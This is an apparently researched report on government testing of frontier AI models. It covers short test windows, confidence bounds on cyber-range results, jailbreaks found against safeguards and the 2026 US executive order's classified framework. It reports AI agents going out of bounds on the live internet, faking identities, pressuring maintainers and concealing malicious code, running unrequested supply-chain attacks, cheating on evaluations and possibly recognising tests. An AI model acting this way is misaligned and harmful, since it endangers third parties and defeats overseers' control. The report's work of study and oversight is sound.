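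Newer system cards are less specific. UK AISI's published findings on Opus 5 give no dates, and neither do OpenAI's summaries of the two institutes' cyber tests of GPT-5.5. For Astra, UK AISI reported only that limited testing time reduced the depth of its analysis. The institute did not complete its tests of how well Astra could evade monitoring during long tasks.

A week can be enough to run existing automated tests and compare the results with those of older models, but it is rarely enough to investigate unexpected results. Charnock and colleagues found that testers with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods, build tools for a particular model or repeat tests that went wrong. Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests models for deception, decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop.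 Longer testing periods require developers' staff to spend more time supervising testers and may delay the launch.

Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing window. With log-probabilities, for example, testers can directly estimate how likely the model is to give a certain answer instead of asking the same question hundreds of times. This works well for short answers but helps much less when success depends on thousands of steps in a simulated cyberattack.

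### An illustrative calculation

In a hypothetical test, a model tries *n* times to break into a simulated company network on its own and never succeeds. Its true success rate could still be above zero, because it may have failed every time by chance.

If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is exactly 5%:

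*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true rate were higher than this, the testers would see *n* failures in a row less than 5% of the time. Suppose each run takes 12 hours and the testers can do ten at once, day and night.

| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Half a day |
| 60 | 5% | 3 days |
| 100 | 3% | 5 days |
| 160 | 1.9% | 8 days |
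| 299 | Just under 1% | 15 days |

Ten failed runs are weak evidence that a model can't do a task, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten about 35% of the time. Real tests can be this small. UK AISI reported ten attempts by GPT-5.5 at one of its simulated networks, one of which succeeded. Even a 1% success rate may be too high, because an attacker who can try 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

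The testers could finish sooner by doing more runs in parallel. With 100 at a time, the 299 runs would take a day and a half. But the developer would have to raise its request limits, and the runs could use up to about 30 billion tokens at UK AISI's limit of 100 million per run. Extra computing power also wouldn't much speed up the work that people have to do, such as designing the test, reading what the model did and fixing the test if it is broken.

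The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that the chance of success is the same in each and that the testers score every run correctly. If a fault in the simulated network makes the break-in impossible, all 299 runs will fail and the bound will be misleadingly low. The result also applies only to the model version and network that the testers used.

Weak prompting can make the bound misleading even when the arithmetic is right. The 1% applies to the model with the instructions, tools and token budget the testers gave it. A criminal with better instructions or a larger budget might succeed far more often, and repeating the weaker test would never reveal this. OpenAI similarly describes its own evaluations as a lower bound on what Astra might be able to do.

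The bound can also mislead if the model can tell that it is being tested. When UK AISI showed Opus 5 pairs of real usage data and synthetic copies, the model correctly told them apart 95% of the time. In ordinary test runs, it mentioned that it might be in a test only about 10% of the time, but UK AISI warned that a model might notice without writing so. If a model deliberately fails when it recognises a test, testers who do more runs will estimate its behaviour in tests more precisely but learn little about what it can do elsewhere. They might expose the problem by fine-tuning the model to perform the task or by examining its activations for signs that it has recognised the test. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI is known to have had that kind of access to an unreleased model.

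## What government tests have found

UK AISI has published most of the detailed government test results on new American models. CAISI says little about individual tests and has stopped publishing reports. In some of the published tests, the institutes found faults that the developer could fix, such as a filter that a particular trick could bypass. In others, they measured a dangerous skill, which a developer can restrict but can't patch.

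### Joint tests and repairs in 2024 and 2025

The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to share access to models and test them jointly. They first tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together, and then OpenAI's o1. UK AISI describes both tests as pre-deployment and published posts about them on 19 November and 18 December 2024. There is no public sign that either test changed a release.

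In 2025 the institutes did more work on safeguards. They tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that block attempts at misuse, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic deployed the models, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The testers got past the filters by hiding instructions, disguising their requests and using software to improve their attacks automatically, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. They also found *universal jailbreaks*, single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of dangerous request. In response, Anthropic changed the system's design and improved particular filters.

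CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent took longer to develop. Its team found two flaws but at first believed OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Once the team combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws quickly, but it had already released the product to customers.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some by changing its products, and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or trained its filters. By the end of the most intensive period of testing, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack. According to OpenAI, they also set off so many alarms while developing one that it would probably have banned an ordinary user.

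These repairs made attacks harder but did not prevent them. Between two generations of models, the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, about a 40-fold increase, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they had tried. In April 2026, they needed about six hours to find a way to neutralise GPT-5.5's safeguards and get dangerous answers to every malicious prompt they had prepared, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today.

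### Simulated attacks on company networks

UK AISI measures hacking skill partly with *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of separate expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. UK AISI told the model to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The institute normally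 switched off the developer's cyber classifiers in its cyber tests.

Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which shows that it can complete the attack but gives only a rough estimate of how reliably. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

In May, UK AISI reported that a later checkpoint of the same model had finished 6 of 10 attempts. The difference could be due to chance, since two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least this much more than a third of the time. A second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, gives better evidence of improvement. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems. The later one finished 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

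GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 in an earlier UK AISI result. UK AISI had tested the model before its launch. It also describes its April test of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic limited to selected organisations, as pre-deployment. UK AISI does not report in either post that the results delayed a release.

Both ranges were easier than many real targets because the model started with network access, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms had no consequences. A model may also earn a score without using the skill the test is supposed to measure. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

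The institute's shorter hacking tasks were becoming too easy as well. UK AISI uses them to estimate the longest task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. But only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so UK AISI could not tell how much further the model's abilities went.

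UK AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. A model has to obtain the credentials that control the research network, and the builders did not plant a route to them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists protections including encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and a dedicated computer for administrators. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

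GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that went to the end, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. UK AISI saw the successful models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

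| Model | Simulated network | Runs completed | 95% interval | Before general release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Yes |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | Yes |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 (May result) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Unclear |
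| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% | Unclear |

The intervals do not account for faults in the test, and Zero Energy had one. An error in a router's settings let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without any passwords. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, the error can't explain why only the newer models succeeded. But it does mean the test did not show them breaking in from outside.

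UK AISI had also switched off the cyber classifiers and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and the network had no security team to respond to an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also said the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones.

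UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model in mid-November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI said it had released the model with stricter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help and required an extra security review for wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Neither outlet reports that the test delayed the release. UK AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A few months earlier, UK AISI had left the internet on, and the agents had used it to target real people.

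### The July 2026 incident and Anthropic's halt

In late July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Selected organisations already had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model behind most of these actions, so this was not a check before first release.

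In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent people messages and files, some of them harmful, to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run its code.

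Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. By that count, agents went out of bounds in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, and in 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These aren't reliable estimates of how often either model would do this elsewhere, partly because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, according to OpenAI (2026).

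The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. UK AISI had no real-time monitoring of the test and discovered the problem only when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It then stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

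The test's design contributed to what happened. The instructions specified which simulated networks the agents could attack but not how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going out of bounds. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. The criticism is fair, and UK AISI admits that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. But nobody had told the agent to deceive people, and agents also went out of bounds in some runs where the instructions were correct.

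UK AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access. It is also adding live monitoring and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. These controls make a test safer but may make it less realistic, since a human attacker can search for information and download tools. OpenAI said it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access and reduced safeguards, so testers may find both harder to get.

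Private testing had also gone wrong. Anthropic identified four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

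Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July and has since lifted the halt. The UK AISI incident can't have been the original reason, because the test runs involved in it began two days after the halt. Those runs included Mythos 5, so the halt apparently did not cover all government testing.

### Unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI then looked for similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra before its public release, this time in a simulation. With its cyber classifiers off, the model completed an unrequested *supply-chain attack* (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities, deceived simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

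Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. But unclear permission doesn't explain all of them, because Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to put only listed, local systems in scope.

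OpenAI's own tests produced very different results. The company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks.

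Both sets of results can be right, because a model can behave better than its predecessor in most situations and worse in one kind of difficult task. UK AISI drew on information from earlier incidents, so its 29.2% figure is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. UK AISI also warned that the model may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently as a result. OpenAI acknowledges the same weakness in its own tests. OpenAI's average across many tasks could easily hide a rare failure, which is a good reason for an outside tester to look for one.

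OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite the findings. Its system card described the simulated attacks at launch, according to Socket, but the launch announcement did not mention them. In its own account, published on 28 September, UK AISI said that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but that isolating and monitoring the model might also be necessary.

### Releases that a government held up

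No government test result is known to have delayed or stopped a frontier model's general release. The US government intervened in two releases in 2026, but neither developer attributes the intervention to a government test.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations. Three days later the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards after the release and used the model to identify software flaws.

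Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. It said that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the only attack demonstration Fable 5 had written. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests.

According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own test gave little support to the suspension and may have helped to end it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that it had relaxed them (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

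The other case did involve a delay before general release. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI showed the government its plans for the model and what the model could do, and the government then asked the company to begin with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed and said it expected to release the model generally in the coming weeks. It did not attribute the request to a particular test result, so the government may have relied on CAISI's work, OpenAI's own findings or general caution.

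### What early access added

The repairs to safeguards are the best evidence that early access is useful. Anthropic could change its filters before people began using the models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that this opportunity is lost if testers see a model only after launch. Still, OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent after release, which a developer that publishes its model's weights could not do.

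The hacking tests gave developers much less to fix. Finding and exploiting software flaws is also useful to defenders, so a developer may not want to remove the skill. It can limit who gets the full version, but it doesn't need a government test to decide to do that. OpenAI, for example, says in *Path to Astra* that it concluded from its own investigation that GPT-6 Astra met its "critical" threshold for cyber capability.

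Measuring a capability early helps a government most if it uses the time to prepare. After Zero Energy, the NCSC told British organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date, take unnecessary systems off the internet and patch exposed ones within hours. The advice was useful, but it came on 1 December, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release. The government may have warned some organisations privately, but the public had no time to prepare before the model came out.

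Defenders may still have some time before criminals can use a similar model without a developer's safeguards. UK AISI found in July that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In a joint assessment with CAISI that month, it found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, also trailed the leading American models. If the same gap holds for GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model could match it between January and April 2027. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach this level sometime in 2027.

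Some problems appear only after testing has ended. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says that the most worrying behaviour Anthropic reported in Mythos Preview emerged later, during monitored use inside the company. The institute concludes that testing before release is still necessary but that developers should rely more on gradual release and continued monitoring. UK AISI's Astra test supports this view because its testers had earlier incidents to work from, and the institute says that finding kinds of failure no previous model has shown is still an unsolved technical problem.

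## The US order of June 2026 and its classified framework

CAISI negotiates its own access with each company. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a second route for models with strong hacking abilities and gave the main decision to the NSA. The order's section on frontier models is about a page long and leaves the practical rules to a framework that officials had 60 days to write. They finished on time, but the White House has refused to publish the framework, so most of what the public knows about the scheme comes from the order.

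### How section 3 works

Section 3 of the order directs agencies to build a classified benchmark for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold is a covered frontier model. The order gives no score, example or list of skills, so an outsider can't tell from it whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 would be covered. Agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

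The NSA director then makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase is ambiguous because the previous sentence is about choosing the threshold, not judging a particular model. The director probably does both, since the order names nobody else to decide whether a given model has passed the threshold.

The framework is meant to give developers three options. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners.

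The government has to learn something about a model before deciding whether it is covered, but the 30-day period applies only to covered models. The order sets no time limit for this earlier stage and doesn't specify what the developer should hand over. One company might send its own test results, while another might give the NSA a login for several weeks. The government could therefore have some access to a model for much longer than 30 days.

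The framework is supposed to limit how the government may use the model. A developer would want to know, for example, whether the NSA could use an unreleased model to look for flaws in a foreign government's software. The framework is also supposed to set terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider threats.

The developer and the government choose trusted partners together, but the order doesn't specify who decides if they disagree. Early access under the order is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. For example, a power company might use a covered model to find flaws in its control systems before criminals have a similar tool. Under another part of the order, the Treasury and other agencies set up a clearinghouse to confirm such flaws and coordinate patches.

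OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, before the framework existed, followed a similar pattern. OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), that it had told the government which partners were taking part. The announcement does not say whether the government could reject a partner.

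### When the 30 days run

Under the order, the 30-day window comes before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", which may be weeks or months before public release. The word "other" suggests that the government counts as a trusted partner too. News reports often describe the window as 30 days before public release. For example, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* refers to access "for up to 30 days before release", and the Croatian news site tportal places the 30 days before a model's public presentation.

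The difference matters most when a developer plans a long restricted release. For example, a developer might give trusted partners a covered model on 10 October and release it to the public on 1 December.

| Reading | Government access can start | Government's lead over trusted partners | Government's lead over the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order's text | 10 September | 30 days | 82 days |
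| The common misreading | 1 November | None; partners are 22 days ahead | 30 days |

If the misreading were correct, a bank could have the model three weeks before the NSA. The government would then be testing a model that outsiders could already misuse or leak, and would have no time to advise on who should get the model first.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still comply with the order's text. The order doesn't explain what happens if a developer skips the restricted release and goes straight to the public. The window would then presumably end at the public launch.

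A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days. The White House has not explained the change, but developers would have had little reason to volunteer their models for that long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5, so under the draft the government could still have been testing one model when its successor was ready. Thirty days would still give testers much longer than the week or so they have usually had.

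### Whether a developer can refuse

Under the order, a developer can decline to show the government a model and still release it, and the order sets no penalty for doing so. Although the order is often described as a licensing system, Section 3 expressly does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Just Security, an online law journal, argued in June that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would have blocked an attempt.

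The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. It points to the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came ten days after the order, and to OpenAI's agreement two weeks later to limit its release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. The center concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

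These events are good evidence that the government can hold up a release, but weaker evidence about the framework, because officials finished it more than three weeks after the green light. The government acted against Anthropic through export controls, which it could already use before the order. The ban on licensing doesn't limit that power, because it only rules out reading section 3 as a source of authority, and another clause preserves the authority that agencies already have by law. A developer is therefore free to refuse a test under the order, but the government might respond with some other law.

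The claim that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking is partly true. The word "voluntary" applies to the framework, not the benchmark. The NSA doesn't need a developer's consent to test a model it can get another way, such as by downloading public weights or using a product that is on sale. The order also doesn't let a developer veto the finding that its model is covered.

The part of the order on benchmarking gives the NSA no power to demand an unreleased model, so a developer can opt out of testing before release by not handing the model over. If the NSA later decides that the released model is covered, that decision creates no duty for the developer under the order. It mainly makes the model eligible for the voluntary window and lets federal agencies help hospitals, local governments and others obtain it for defence.

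### Who leads and who is consulted

Three departments lead the work under the order, two of them through their security agencies. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

| Body | Building the benchmark and framework | Deciding whether a model is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads | No named role |
| NSA, for the Defense Department | Leads | Decides |
| CISA, for the Department of Homeland Security | Leads | Consulted |
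| ONCD, for the White House chief of staff | Consulted | Consulted |
| The president's science and technology adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| NIST, for the Commerce Department | Consulted | No named role |

The order doesn't explain why it puts the Treasury at the top for a hacking test, which looks like an odd choice. Possible reasons are that the Treasury also leads the clearinghouse for software flaws and that banks are among the most likely targets of an AI-assisted attack. CISA has a leading role too, even though it got access to Mythos Preview late.

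NIST's position is the more surprising, given CAISI's experience testing models. The lead agencies can bring in others "as appropriate", so they could ask CAISI to do much of the work. The NSA already belongs to CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce. But the order doesn't require the lead agencies to use CAISI or specify how the new tests fit with the existing agreements, so CAISI and the NSA might both test a company's model for the same skills within a month.

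### Tests for biological and chemical risks

The benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that was average at hacking but gave expert help with growing a dangerous virus would not be a covered frontier model, so the 30-day window would not apply to it. The order does not assign anyone to test for that risk.

In practice the job remains with CAISI and its taskforce, and CAISI's agreements are broad enough to cover it. When CAISI announced the agreements with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* described threats "ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse". UK AISI also tests American models for biological misuse.

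The gap may be smaller than it looks, because general-purpose models tend to improve in several fields at once. A model that passes the NSA's threshold may well be strong in biology too. The order doesn't prevent the government from running biological tests during the 30 days, unless the conditions on use rule them out. But whether the government gets the extra time would depend on the model's hacking score, which is a poor guide to its knowledge of pathogens.

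### The framework of August 2026

The order set a deadline of 1 August for the framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final, and the administration briefed companies the next day. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

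A few details have come out through the press. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests are about hacking. According to The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT*, a White House official gave finding vulnerabilities and getting into external networks as examples. Semafor's *View* relays a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones. The White House has also excluded open-weight models, though the NSA could still download and benchmark them.

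Accounts differ on how much the companies knew beforehand. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which relies on Axios. But those three companies and Meta had not seen details by the day of the briefing, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Both reports could be right if the companies saw an early draft but not the finished text. Semafor also reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, and that companies outside the briefing might struggle to decide whether to join.

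The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, and the most detailed news since then has come from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. It sued in federal court in Washington on 1 September, according to Berg (2026), in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. In mid-September it narrowed its request to four things:

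- the text of the framework
- the terms on which AI companies join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE
- the documents that identify the trusted partners
- the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse

On 30 October, ONCD replied that the government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government withheld them despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. No later publication is known.

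The government had to list the records it was withholding. They include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May. If that is the draft with the 90-day window, its release might show why the length of the window changed.

The government relies on three exemptions to withhold the framework. Exemption 1 protects classified national security information, Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps secret, and Exemption 5 protects privileged communications within the government, such as advice given before a decision. Exemption 5 seems a poor fit for a finished policy that officials have presented to companies, although it might cover parts of the document.

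Exemption 1 covers only classified information, but an official's comment in August suggests that at least some of the framework is unclassified. The official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, tportal reported. Agencies normally have to release the parts of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, but ONCD says it can't separate any.

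### Who has taken part

The government has published no list of participants. On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that the agency was talking to developers and wanted access to "all the models". He did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He also did not confirm that any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model, or that the scheme was fully running, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026).

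Kosiba's goal is much wider than the order's window, which applies only to covered models. He seems to have been talking partly about use access, since he also discussed how the NSA acquires AI for its own work. The agency could use a company's online service or run a copy of the company's model on government computers.

GPT-6 Astra is the only model that a developer is known to have submitted. Altman said OpenAI had submitted it for review, according to CBS News, which also reported that companies don't have to disclose their participation or the results. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. A full 30-day window ending that day would have started on 4 August, the day of the White House briefing. If trusted partners had Astra before 3 September, the government either had access for less than 30 days before they did or got access before it briefed companies on the framework. Altman's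 statement doesn't show which happened, or whether the NSA found Astra to be covered.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a separate set of voluntary promises about companies' own controls and audits, so signing it doesn't show that a company takes part in the framework. On 3 December officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The terms of the June order still stand, because Trump's September order on the term "super intelligence" doesn't require agencies to alter earlier presidential actions, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026).

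### The argument over secrecy

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A model trained on published tasks could score well without being equally good at real attacks. A developer that wanted to avoid the label could train its model to fail them. Foreign intelligence services could also learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA most and, from how it tests for them, something about its own methods.

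Semafor's columnist adds that the scheme's real use is to give the US government a head start on upcoming models. A government would want to keep its knowledge of a model's offensive and defensive value private anyway. He concedes that nobody would trust secret safety tests for cars or medicines, but argues that there is little to hide yet because nobody can certify an AI model as safe.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that people want evaluations so that someone independent can confirm or reject a developer's claims, and that a secret process can't provide this. According to the article, details useful to an attacker should stay classified, but there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria.

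The order fits the columnist's view better, since it gives the government early warning and contains no pass mark or promise of a public verdict. That justifies hiding the test questions and some of the results, but not the procedure. UK AISI has described its simulated networks and published models' success rates on them without releasing a guide to breaking in, so a government can disclose much about a cyber test and still protect the sensitive part. Whether to publish the exact threshold is a harder question, because companies could plan for a public threshold but could also aim just below it.

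Secrecy about trusted partners is harder to defend. A rural hospital can't apply for early access if it doesn't know the criteria, and a company that loses out to a competitor can't tell whether the choice was fair. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly gives one political party a new model before an election and refuses the other. There is no public evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out under the current arrangement.

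Members of Congress also criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy in the week of the briefing, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Several senators wrote to the administration to ask for information about the framework. Representative Greg Casar has criticised the framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

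The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the most specific proposals. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from research centres that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

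Publishing the criteria would do little harm to security, because they would reveal nothing about the benchmark. The assessors would be a more limited improvement. They would be independent of the companies, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them and already pays for much of their work. They might catch a technical error in the benchmark, such as a task that a model can pass by cheating. They would be less likely to challenge the NSA in public, and if their reports were classified, nobody outside the government would know whether they had challenged it.

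## US agencies with and without access

When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared in early April 2026, two months before the June order, no published rule determined which US agencies would get it. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic limited it to about 40 organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, and named 12 of them. The NSA reportedly had the model that month, but CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, reportedly did not.

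### From April to June 2026

Civilian agencies soon began asking for the model. On 14 April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, emailed them that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) might release a modified version to them and was working on safeguards first. Three days later an OMB spokesperson said the office was giving agencies no access and had no policy process under way, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026).

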